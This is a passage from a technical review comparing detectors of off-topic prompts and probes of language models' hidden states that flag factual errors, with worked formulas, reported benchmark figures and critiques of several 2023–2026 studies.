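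Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the calculation in full. The system takes the last token's hidden state at nine evenly spaced layers, standardises each entry using the bank's mean and standard deviation, and scales the result to length 1. At each layer it finds the 13 bank prompts with the smallest cosine distance $d_i$ to the new one. These neighbours vote, with closer ones counting for more:

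$$s_\ell = \frac{\sum_i y_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an off-topic neighbour and 0 for an on-topic one. With three neighbours, two off-topic at distances 0.2 and 0.4 and one on-topic at 0.5, the weights are 5, 2.5 and 2, and the score is 7.5 / 9.5, or about 0.79. The final hidden-state score is a weighted average over layers. Layers count for more if the two classes' means are far apart there relative to the spread within each class.

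Doubling all three distances would leave the score at 0.79. The vote depends on which kind of example is nearer, so a request that is far from everything in the bank does not stand out as it would with a Mahalanobis distance. kNNGuard therefore suits a deployer better if they can list the kinds of off-topic requests to expect.

The hidden states that a detector reads also depend on the instructions the model is given. kNNGuard normally puts an instruction before each prompt to classify it as on-topic or off-topic, so the last hidden state may contain the model's own classification as well as the subject of the prompt. The instruction is optional, but an operator who uses it will probably need an extra pass through the model, since the customer-facing assistant runs under different instructions.

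The full system adds a second nearest-neighbour score from a sentence encoder, a small separate model that turns a text into one vector. If one score is clearly further from 0.5 than the other, the system uses only that score. Otherwise, it blends the two.

Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary from the company that developed the method with Lancaster University, gives results as F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

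$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The combined system reached 99.1% on coding instructions and 95.3% on medical prompts, and wrongly flagged at most 0.9% of allowed inputs in these domains. Building the 100-prompt bank took about 8 seconds, while fine-tuning the same base model on a much larger dataset took nearly seven hours. A vendor reported these figures for its own method, but the short setup time follows from the design.

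Ronchetti found that the method performs much worse on long prompts. He tested it on harmful-content moderation with two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, using a bank of prompts of up to 256 tokens. The hidden-state score had an average AUROC of 0.742 on test prompts of similar length, but only 0.554, close to guessing, on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. One cause is that last-token states shift as the text gets longer, so a long prompt looks unlike every prompt in a bank of short ones, regardless of its content.

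Using a second bank of longer prompts raised the figure to 0.722. Ronchetti then scored the hidden state at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, which raised it to 0.828. These tests concern harm, but the length shift does not depend on what the labels mean, so it would probably affect a topic monitor too. A developer should at least check that the bank contains prompts as long as the ones users send.

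### One-class classifiers

A one-class classifier learns a boundary around the in-domain examples and treats everything outside as foreign. The usual choice is the one-class support vector machine, which scores a state by its weighted similarity to the training examples:

$$f(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(h_i, h) - \rho$$

The function $K$ measures similarity, for example by decreasing smoothly with distance. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho$ so that most in-domain examples have a positive score while the region of positive scores stays small. A negative score means the state lies outside the boundary, which can bend around several clusters.

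Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, fitted a boundary at each layer of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, with AI and machine learning as the domain. Some layers separated the test prompts very well. But Pan used only 20 examples to fit the boundary, 20 to set the threshold and 20 to test it, so a single mistake changes the accuracy by five percentage points. With so many layers compared on so few prompts, some will look good by luck. The prompts were also easy to tell apart. For example, an in-domain prompt was about the components of an LSTM cell (a kind of neural network), and an off-domain prompt was a request for a margarita recipe. Pan describes the work as exploratory, and it shows little more than that the method can run on hidden states.

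Pan's experiment used labelled examples of both kinds to set the threshold, so even this one-class method needed some off-domain text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues combine the two approaches for safety filtering. They measure nearest-neighbour distances among typical safe prompts and fit a one-class model to statistics based on those distances, to flag whatever doesn't look like normal use.

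### Transitions between layers

Shaheen and Mendelson use in-domain text only, and look at how a model's internal features change with depth. They get the features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. An SAE encodes the state and then tries to rebuild it:

$$z = \mathrm{Enc}(h), \qquad \hat h = \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active features, so most entries of $z$ are zero. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as talk of company earnings. In Shaheen and Mendelson's experiments, each layer of Gemma 2 has its own ready-made SAE with about 16,000 features. Their detector scores a text as follows:

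1. Run the text through the model and encode every token's hidden state with that layer's SAE.
2. Average each feature over the tokens, which gives one list of features per layer.
3. Remove features that are active in a large share of ordinary text, since they carry little information about the domain.
4. Keep the ten strongest remaining features at each layer and discard their strengths. Call this set $A_\ell$.
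5. Compare the sets at neighbouring layers with the pairs that occurred in in-domain text.

For the last step, take two neighbouring layers. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of in-domain texts in which feature $i$ is in the first layer's set and feature $j$ is in the second's, and let $D$ be the number of features. The probability of a transition from $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \to j) = \frac{\alpha + n_{ij}}{\alpha D + \sum_k n_{ik}}$$

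The constant $\alpha$ gives pairs that never occurred a nonzero probability. The detector averages $-\log P(i \to j)$ over all 100 pairs between two layers, then averages the results over the layers. A high score means the text produces combinations that were rare in the domain.

Suppose a "card security" feature is active at layer 5 in 80 of the bank's training texts. Each text has ten active features at layer 6, so the counts for "card security" add up to 800. With $\alpha = 1$ and a toy SAE of 200 features, a layer-6 feature that was active in 60 of those texts has a probability of 61/1,000 and contributes 2.8 to the score before averaging. One that never occurred with "card security" has a probability of 1/1,000 and contributes 6.9.

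To find out whether transitions add anything to the features themselves, Shaheen and Mendelson first tried a cruder version. They made a registry of everything seen in the in-domain text, and scored new texts by how much of it reappeared. They ran 12 comparisons for each version:

| What the registry holds | AUROC | False positive rate when catching 95% of off-domain texts |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.845 | 45% |
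| Pairs from neighbouring layers | 0.916 | 39% |
| Triples from three layers in a row | 0.913 | 41% |

Pairs clearly beat single features, and triples add nothing further. But part of the gain may have nothing to do with depth, because any pair of features is more specific evidence than a single feature. The analysis doesn't include pairs from the same layer, which might have done as well. The false positive rates are also high. A bank using the pairs version at this setting would flag about two in five legitimate requests.

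The main experiments use the transition probabilities, and compare them with a likelihood ratio. This baseline works like the ratio that Emde and colleagues use, except that its in-domain model is a fine-tuned copy of the general one. It reads no hidden states, but it requires fine-tuning and a second model. The AUROC scores are:

| In-domain text, with off-domain text in brackets | Transitions, 2B | Ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 9B |
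|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (film reviews from IMDB) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| One class of AG News (the other three), average of four runs | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| SNIPS requests about music, books and films (weather and restaurants) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| ROSTD assistant requests (its off-domain set) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CLINC150, all 150 intents (its off-domain set) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

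The likelihood ratio is almost perfect when the off-domain text comes from an entirely different source. The transition method also has a high AUROC there, but with the 2B model it had to flag 62% of the newsgroup posts to catch 95% of film reviews, while the ratio had to flag only 0.7%. On AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, the transition method was far better. A likelihood ratio can respond to style as much as to subject, and news articles about business and technology are written in much the same way, which may explain the difference.

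Some of the remaining errors on AG News are disagreements with the labels that few readers would call mistakes. The detector accepted a Sci/Tech article about Gateway's quarterly loss when the domain was Business, and a Business article about Microsoft's messaging software when the domain was Sci/Tech.

CLINC150 was harder. With the 2B model, the transition method had to flag 83% of in-domain requests to catch 95% of off-domain ones. Shaheen and Mendelson think the SAE features are too coarse to separate intents as narrow as a particular banking query. However, the detector only had to separate all 150 intents together from everything else, and a domain that broad contains so many transitions that few can look unusual. Training on one narrow intent at a time would help to decide between these explanations. They also suggest that the 9B model does better on CLINC150 because it has more capacity,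 but this is hard to reconcile with its results on AG News, SNIPS and ROSTD, where it did worse than the 2B model.

They justify using SAEs by testing the same kind of sequence model on raw hidden states, which lowered the average AUROC on AG News from 0.912 to 0.753. But they kept only the positions of the 32 strongest entries. A single entry of a hidden state may not mean anything on its own, so this was close to the worst way to use raw states. A Mahalanobis distance on the full vectors would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

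### A topic for every generated token

Mallagundla and Patel (2026) make that comparison more fairly, for a different task, in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*. Their system, TopicScope, assigns every token one of seven topics: enterprise documents, general news, customer service, legal, financial, human resources and healthcare. The label can change partway through a response.

The training data are 10,000 synthetic conversations, each with one prompt and one response. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote them and marked where each topic began and ended. About four fifths cover more than one topic. A quarter of these multi-topic conversations change subject without a phrase such as "On a separate note", so that a detector can't find every change by looking for such phrases.

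Gemma 3, in its 1B or 4B version, then processes each finished conversation in a single prefill pass. SAEs encode the hidden states from the last ten layers, and TopicScope keeps 150 features per layer. The simplest selection rule keeps the features with the largest total activation. Two other rules use the topic labels, and one of them picks the features whose average activation differs most between topics relative to their spread within a topic. A fourth approach, dynamic selection, keeps the strongest features for each token.

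The chosen features go into a small network that predicts a topic for each token from that token and earlier ones. Mallagundla and Patel trained three kinds: a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the text; a convolutional network, which uses the last 379 tokens; and a small transformer, which can attend to the whole conversation. On 1,500 held-out conversations, the macro-F1 (the average F1 over the seven topics) was between 92% and 97% with every selection rule except the simplest.

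The test in decode used 1,000 held-out prompts, with Gemma writing its own responses. The causal mask makes the hidden states the same in prefill and decode, so the real change was that the detectors had been trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's prose and now had to label Gemma's. These responses have no token labels, so Mallagundla and Patel measured the share of tokens that were assigned a topic requested in the prompt. With dynamic or label-based selection, the share was 90–98% for both models and all three networks. Each prompt includes requests for 2.65 of the seven topics on average, so random labels would score around 38%.

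A detector could also score well on this measure by reading the topics from the prompt and ignoring the response. To check for this, the researchers deleted one requested topic from finished responses but left it in the prompt. The detectors then assigned the deleted topic to only 1–4% of response tokens on average, so they seem to depend on the response.

A stricter measure is whether every requested topic got at least a tenth of the tokens. Detectors using the simplest selection rule passed 95–99% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna's responses, but only 34–69% on Gemma's. Mallagundla and Patel attribute most of the gap to Gemma, which they say skips topics when a prompt asks for several. That is plausible, but some of the gap must come from the detectors, because switching from the simplest selection rule to a label-based one raised the convolutional network's pass rate from 34% to 81% on the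 same responses from the 4B model.

Raw hidden states worked about as well as SAE features. With the 4B model, the convolutional network reached a macro-F1 of 97.5% on raw states, compared with 97.1% for the best SAE version, and results in decode were broadly similar. The benefit of the SAE is a smaller detector. With a fixed set of features, a detector for the 4B model has 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for one that reads raw states. The similar performance weakens Shaheen and Mendelson's case for SAEs, at least where token labels are available for training.

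TopicScope is not yet a working off-domain alarm. It has no off-topic class, so it gives any text outside its seven topics one of the seven labels. When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk into responses, the detectors mostly labelled them as general news. For some detectors, a drop in confidence did reveal these asides, with an AUROC of up to 0.92. For the convolutional network with dynamic selection, the AUROC was only 0.54 on the 1B model and 0.51 on the 4B, so its confidence was almost useless for detecting them, even though it was one of the most accurate detectors on ordinary text.

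The detector's topics also have to match the deployer's rules. A "financial" label could cover both questions about an account balance, which the bank's assistant may answer, and advice about shares, which it must not give. The bank would need to retrain the detector on its own categories.

Mallagundla and Patel did not test where a detector locates topic changes in generated text, because that would require token labels for Gemma's responses. Their conversations also have only one turn, while the gradual drift that motivates the work happens over many turns. TopicScope only applies labels, and no experiment stops or changes a response after a topic switch.

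### Classifiers that read only the text

The subject of a text is usually clear from its words, so a detector without access to the model's internals may work just as well. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained two small classifiers to judge whether a user's prompt is relevant to the developer's instructions. GPT-4o wrote the training data, pairing many sets of instructions with on-topic and off-topic prompts. Because each classifier takes the instructions as input, it can work in a new deployment without new training examples, which none of the hidden-state detectors above can do as tested.

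One classifier encodes the instructions and the prompt separately before combining them, and the other encodes them as a single text. Both reached an AUROC of 0.99 on 17,201 held-out pairs. Measuring only the similarity between the embeddings of the instructions and the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.89 and, at the chosen threshold, caught only 42% of the off-topic prompts. GPT-4o also generated the test pairs, although Chua and colleagues report consistent results on pairs from three other models.

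NVIDIA offers a larger text-only guard, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It takes the instructions and the conversation up to the latest user message as input, and outputs either "on-topic" or "off-topic". Since the input includes earlier turns, the guard can in principle classify a request such as "And how much tax would I pay on that?", which is hard to classify alone.

Real users' queries are much harder to classify than synthetic ones. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tests off-topic guards on 200 real queries with human labels, 46 of them off-topic. A specially trained 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a macro-F1 of 0.66, against 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.44 for Gemma 3 without the training. The untrained Gemma's macro-F1 and its accuracy of 77% are exactly what a detector that never flags anything would get on this set. The trained version caught some off-topic queries,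 but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 76%.

This is one small test of text-only guards, and even people may find it hard to agree on the labels. But the difference in measures doesn't fully explain the gap between 0.99 on synthetic prompts and 0.66 on real ones. That gap is a reason to discount the high scores of hidden-state detectors too, since TopicScope's figures come entirely from synthetic prompts and Pan's test has only 20 examples.

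### Tests of both on the same data

A few studies test detectors of both kinds on the same data, though only for whole inputs. Mindgard compared kNNGuard with an NVIDIA topic guard fine-tuned for the task, and reports an average F1 of 87.4% for kNNGuard and 82.7% for the NVIDIA guard. kNNGuard took about 47 milliseconds per prompt and the NVIDIA guard 126. Mindgard warns that its results are not fully comparable across guards, because it tested each one only on the domains relevant to it. The kNNGuard version with the 87.4% score also includes the sentence encoder, so the result doesn't isolate the contribution of the hidden states.

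Ronchetti scored the two parts of kNNGuard, the sentence encoder and the hidden states, separately on tasks other than topic detection. For harmful content in prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the sentence encoder had an AUROC of 0.811 in the Qwen tests and 0.758 in the Gemma tests, although it processed only the first 256 tokens. The hidden states scored 0.587 and 0.521 with the original bank. At judging whether a short passage supported an answer, the hidden states did better, scoring 0.99 against about 0.52 for the sentence encoder. A general text embedding seems to capture what a text is about, but not whether one part of it follows from another. If that is right, hidden states have less to add to detecting a change of subject than to detecting an error.

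The "Scoping LLMs" experiments by Delcourt, Baek and colleagues are closer to the bank's problem, and they also act on the detector's verdict. The domain was science and technology questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and everything else counted as off-domain. They trained a logistic-regression probe, a simple linear classifier, on hidden states, and counted every question it rejected as a wrong answer. A good result therefore keeps accuracy high on the science questions and pushes it towards zero elsewhere. For Llama 3.2 3B the accuracies were:

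| Method | Science and technology | Humanities | Social sciences | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.507 | 0.670 | 0.594 | 0.659 |
| Instruction to reject other subjects | 0.476 | 0.515 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.503 | 0.658 | 0.573 | 0.650 |
| The model itself as a classifier | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.435 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.043 |

The probe was the only method that blocked most off-domain questions. It also reduced the 3B model's correct answers on science and technology by about a seventh, and the 1B model's by nearly half, as accuracy fell from 0.382 to 0.201. For a bank, a similar drop would mean that the assistant refuses a large share of the questions it is meant to answer.

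The weak result for fine-tuning may not generalise. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis et al., 2024) found that simple fine-tuning outperformed the other methods when developers had diverse examples of irrelevant requests to train on. The comparison between the probe and the model acting as a classifier is also uneven, because the probe was trained on labelled MMLU questions while the model was very small and was following an instruction. Delcourt and colleagues did not try a text classifier trained on the same questions, which might have matched the probe. Mallagundla and Patel have no text-only baseline, so there is no evidence yet that hidden states work better than text for detecting that a response is going off topic while the model is writing it.

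## Training a probe to predict errors

Readers can tell an answer's subject from its words, but often can't tell whether the answer is correct. "Activate your new card in the app" and "Activate your new card by phone" are equally fluent, and a reader who hasn't seen the bank's help page can't tell which is right. An error probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect wrong answers from the model's hidden states, so it relies on those states being different when the model is wrong.

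### The procedure

Training a probe takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and save its answers. They should come from the model that the probe will monitor, because one model may get a question right that another gets wrong.
2. Label each answer, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. Choose which token's hidden state to read, and at which layer.
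4. Fit the probe to the labelled states, leaving the language model frozen.
5. Test it on answers that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

A linear probe takes the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ and estimates the probability of an error:

$$p_t = \sigma\big(w^\top h_t^{(\ell)} + b\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of $d$ learned weights, $b$ is one learned number, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose that the state is (2, 0.5), the weights are (1, −2) and $b$ is 0.5. The sum is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the binary cross-entropy as small as possible over the training answers:

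$$\mathrm{BCE}(y, p) = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

A score of 0.82 gives a loss of 0.20 if the answer was wrong ($y = 1$) and 1.70 if it was right. For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters, so running it adds almost no computation to generating a token.

### SAPLMA, an early probe for false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, skipped the first step and started from 6,084 ready-made statements on six topics, mostly built from tables of facts. In those, they made false statements by replacing the correct value with one from another row, such as changing "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each statement to OPT-6.7B or Llama 2 7B, saved the last token's hidden state at five of the 32 layers, and trained a separate classifier for each of the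 five. Their method, SAPLMA, uses a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe.

Azaria and Mitchell tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing would give 50%. They also shuffled the true and false labels to see whether the probe could memorise its training data. It fitted only 62.5% of the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% of the real ones.

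The results were worse on text that the model had written. OPT generated 245 factual statements, which three people checked by searching the web. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the best layer's accuracy was 64%. SAPLMA classified about 70% of the statements as true, although just under half were. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the statements to choose a better cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The AUROC was 0.76, so the probe ranked statements better than one would expect from its 64% accuracy.

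Part of the drop probably comes from the training data, since sentences made from a table are tidier than what a model writes freely. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that SAPLMA's training statements are also all affirmative, and describes a finding that linear classifiers trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. A bank's assistant often uses negations such as "you cannot" and "this card does not".

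### Reading the tokens that carry the answer

Free-form answers also make it less obvious which token to read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the last token comes well after the word that determines whether the answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared token positions on ten datasets, using four models that answered without restrictions on length or format. They counted an answer as right if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. For each position, they trained a logistic-regression probe and used validation data to choose which layer it read.

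They define the exact answer tokens as those that would change the answer's correctness if they changed, such as "Hartford" here. These are the AUROC scores for two of the models on trivia and maths questions:

| Token that the probe reads | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
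| Last token generated | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The signal is already fairly strong at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. At that point it can only reflect how likely the model is to get the question right, so it can't separate a good answer from a bad one to the same question. The signal then weakens, peaks at the answer tokens, and partly recovers near the end of the text. The benefit of reading the answer tokens instead of the last generated token varies a lot. On trivia, it was 0.14 for Mistral but only 0.02 for Llama 3.

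An operator also has to find those tokens. For open questions, Orgad and colleagues searched the model's output for the reference answer, and if it wasn't there, they asked Mistral to extract the short answer. A live system has no reference answer, so it would need the extraction step every time, after the model has finished writing. This seems feasible, since models extracted their own answers in 95–99% of 1,000 trivia samples. But the experiments located many right answers by search and wrong ones by extraction, and if the two methods tend to select slightly different tokens, the probe could have learned that difference.

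Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset rarely predicted errors on another better than a score based on the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The reported results also overstate how well the probes transferred, because they give the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. That number can't fall below 0.5, so a useless probe will usually appear slightly better than guessing. A bank would have little reason to trust a probe trained on trivia to predict errors in fee calculations.

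Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose between answers. The model answered each question 30 times, and they kept the answer that the probe rated most likely to be correct. With Mistral, this raised accuracy on all three tasks tested. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model had no consistent preference for the right answer, but was minimal on trivia questions that it usually got right. They present this as a way to diagnose errors rather than fix them, and generating 30 answers to every question would take a lot of compute.

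### Labelling long answers with a web search

A long answer can contain many claims, some right and some wrong, so it has no single answer token or label. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore label entities, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity occupies particular tokens in the text, whereas a claim usually has to be extracted and reworded before anyone can check it, which breaks its link to the tokens.

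To get plenty of errors, they used prompts that ask for as many specific details as possible. Some came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for factual information. They added about ten times as many of their own, on narrow topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted the entities from each response, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".

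Obeso and colleagues count the last two labels as hallucinations, so they treat a true fact as an error if the search fails to confirm it. They discard any entity that doesn't match the response word for word, because the labelling model occasionally annotates text that isn't there.

The labels are noisy. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. For a larger check, Obeso and colleagues had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in 100 of them. The labelling process found 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out as entities.

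At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 entities were false, the process would flag 161 of them and 126 of the 800 sound ones, so 44% of the hallucination labels in the training data would be wrong. The proportion would be lower in text with more errors. The test labels come from the same process, so a perfect probe couldn't score 1, and a probe might score higher by copying the labeller's mistakes, such as flagging true but obscure names. Relabelling 224 responses with Claude Opus 4 changed the probes' AUROC by only about 0.01, but two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

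### Why the loss uses the highest score in a span

The probe uses the linear formula above to score every token, but the labels apply to whole spans, and most of a span may be harmless. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong. If three tokens in a false span score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their average is 0.4, which is below a cut-off of 0.5 even though the probe detected the error. Using the maximum score, 0.9, would flag the span.

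Obeso and colleagues score each span by its maximum when testing, and their training loss mixes the maximum with the error on individual tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} \beta_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{BCE}\Big(y_s,\ \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big)$$

$T$ is the set of all tokens and $S$ is the set of labelled spans. Each token in a span gets the span's label, and all other tokens get 0. The weight $\beta_i$ is 10 inside a span and 1 outside. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each span.

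For the false span with scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the maximum term is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11, so there is little left to correct. The per-token losses average 1.34, mainly because of the two low scores, and reducing that average would teach the probe to raise its score on words like "born" and "in". If the span were sound, the maximum term would be $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30, and training would lower the 0.9 score.

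The lower weight outside spans reduces the effect of errors that the labeller missed, which are treated as correct text. But when $\omega$ reaches 1, tokens outside spans drop out of the loss altogether. The main tests also exclude these tokens and score only the entities that the labeller marked. A live monitor isn't given the entities' locations, so a high score on an ordinary word would set off a false alarm that these tests don't count.

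### Results for Llama-3.3-70B

Obeso and colleagues trained two versions of the linear probe, one on its own and one together with adapters. Adapters are small matrices added to the model's own matrices, here at every layer below the probe, to make the hidden states easier to classify.

They compared both with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of several sampled answers are spread. For each entity in a long answer, the model writes ten continuations from just before it, and GPT-4.1 groups those with the same meaning. If $p(c)$ is the share of continuations in group $c$, the score is

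$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

It is 0 if all ten agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. The AUROC scores were:

| Test set | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

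On LongFact, at a false positive rate of 10%, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated entities, the version with adapters 72%, and semantic entropy 39%. The probes also need much less compute, because semantic entropy requires ten extra continuations for each entity. A comparison with semantic entropy alone can't show whether the probes add enough to the text and the output probabilities to justify reading hidden states.

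The TriviaQA scores are probably higher than a probe would get in ordinary use, because Obeso and colleagues removed the borderline questions. They kept only those that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

The MATH result is more surprising, because the training data contained no maths problems of this kind and Orgad and colleagues had found little transfer between different skills. The larger and more varied training set, with about 25,000 labelled responses from five models, may explain it. Length could also contribute. A maths solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so a longer solution has more chances of a high score, and wrong solutions may tend to be longer. Comparing the probe with a detector that only counts tokens would show how much length matters.

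Adapters change the model's output as well as its hidden states, and the AUROC doesn't show whether the output gets worse. Obeso and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.1-8B. With the light regularisation they used for most experiments, GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's responses to the original's in only 34% of comparisons, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 71% to 67%. They fixed this by adding a loss term that penalises KL divergence from the original model's predictions. With the penalty at a suitable strength, GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model in 53% of comparisons, MMLU accuracy was back at 71%, and the AUROC on LongFact fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. An operator who uses adapters should include this penalty.

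Many errors state a wrong relation between things that exist, and entity labels can miss these too. For example, "Your new card is already active when it arrives" is false at the example bank but contains no invented name or number. The labelling process caught some of these errors by marking longer phrases, but the probe is trained mainly to detect invented details. The labels also reflect what is true according to the web, so a bank would need new labels to check whether an answer agrees with its own help page.

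### Transfer between answer lengths and between models

Short answers are far cheaper to label than long ones, but Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short ones. When tested on long answers, probes trained on short answers trailed those trained on long ones by about 0.10, and adding more short training examples didn't close the gap. An operator whose assistant writes long answers will probably need labelled long answers for training.

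However, labels can be shared between models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's responses as on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02. Another model's answers may therefore be good enough for the first step of the procedure, although the model's own are the natural choice.

Probes with adapters also worked on text that another model had written, though they typically scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Probes on larger models did better, and errors by smaller models were easier to catch. This method requires an extra pass to run the finished text through the monitoring model, but it would let a bank check a commercial model whose hidden states it can't access.

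The same result makes it doubtful that the probe mainly detects the generating model's uncertainty. The monitoring model did not generate the text and can use only the text and its own knowledge. A probe that works nearly as well on the monitoring model may mostly be recognising the kinds of detail that models tend to invent.

### Stopping when the probe raises an alarm

Obeso and colleagues also tested using the probe to decide when a model should abstain. They ran it while five models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention such as "I don't know".

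For Llama-3.3-70B with a threshold of 0.5, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Multiplying the two figures gives the number of right and wrong answers per 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right, no probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, no probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
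| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

With the probe stopping some of its answers, the 70B model gave 83% fewer wrong answers but also 55% fewer right ones. Stopping answers at random would have removed the same share of both, so the probe was better than chance at choosing which ones to stop. It didn't improve any answer, and half of the remaining answers were still wrong. Obeso and colleagues conclude that losing about half of the correct answers makes the approach impractical for now.

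A single token scoring above the threshold is enough to stop a response, so the system would wrongly stop long answers more often than short ones like those in SimpleQA. If each token of a sound answer had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, the system would stop a sound 100-token answer 63% of the time. The real figure would be lower because scores on neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but a threshold chosen on short answers would still need checking on long ones.

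### Choosing the layer

Published work gives no fixed rule for where to attach a probe:

| Probe | Model | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell, ready-made statements | Llama 2 7B | 16 of 32 (best of five) | 50% |
| Azaria and Mitchell, ready-made statements | OPT-6.7B | 20 of 32 (best of five) | 63% |
| Azaria and Mitchell, the model's own statements | OPT-6.7B | 28 of 32 (best of five) | 88% |
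| Liang and Wang | Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 32 (found by search) | 69% |
| Obeso and colleagues | all five models | fixed in advance | 95% |

Orgad and colleagues also found that middle to later layers often worked best. Obeso and colleagues used 95% as a default, so their results don't show that it is better than, say, 70%.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) used the same kind of entity labels and searched automatically for the layer to probe. The method tries a few layers, uses the results to predict which others look promising, and tries those next. Liang and Wang also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, and report an AUROC of 0.95 on LongFact, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe.

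The reported AUROC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places for every probe, which looks like a reporting error. For Qwen2.5-7B, the search selected layer 29, although the model has only 28 blocks. The linear probe had the higher AUROC on HealthBench, so it is still unclear whether a nonlinear probe is worth the extra parameters.

The best layer to probe can change even within one model. For OPT, it moved from layer 20 to layer 28 when Azaria and Mitchell switched from ready-made statements to ones the model generated. Because the useful depth seems to depend on the model and the task, *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) ran SAPLMA at a middle, an upper-middle and the final layer.

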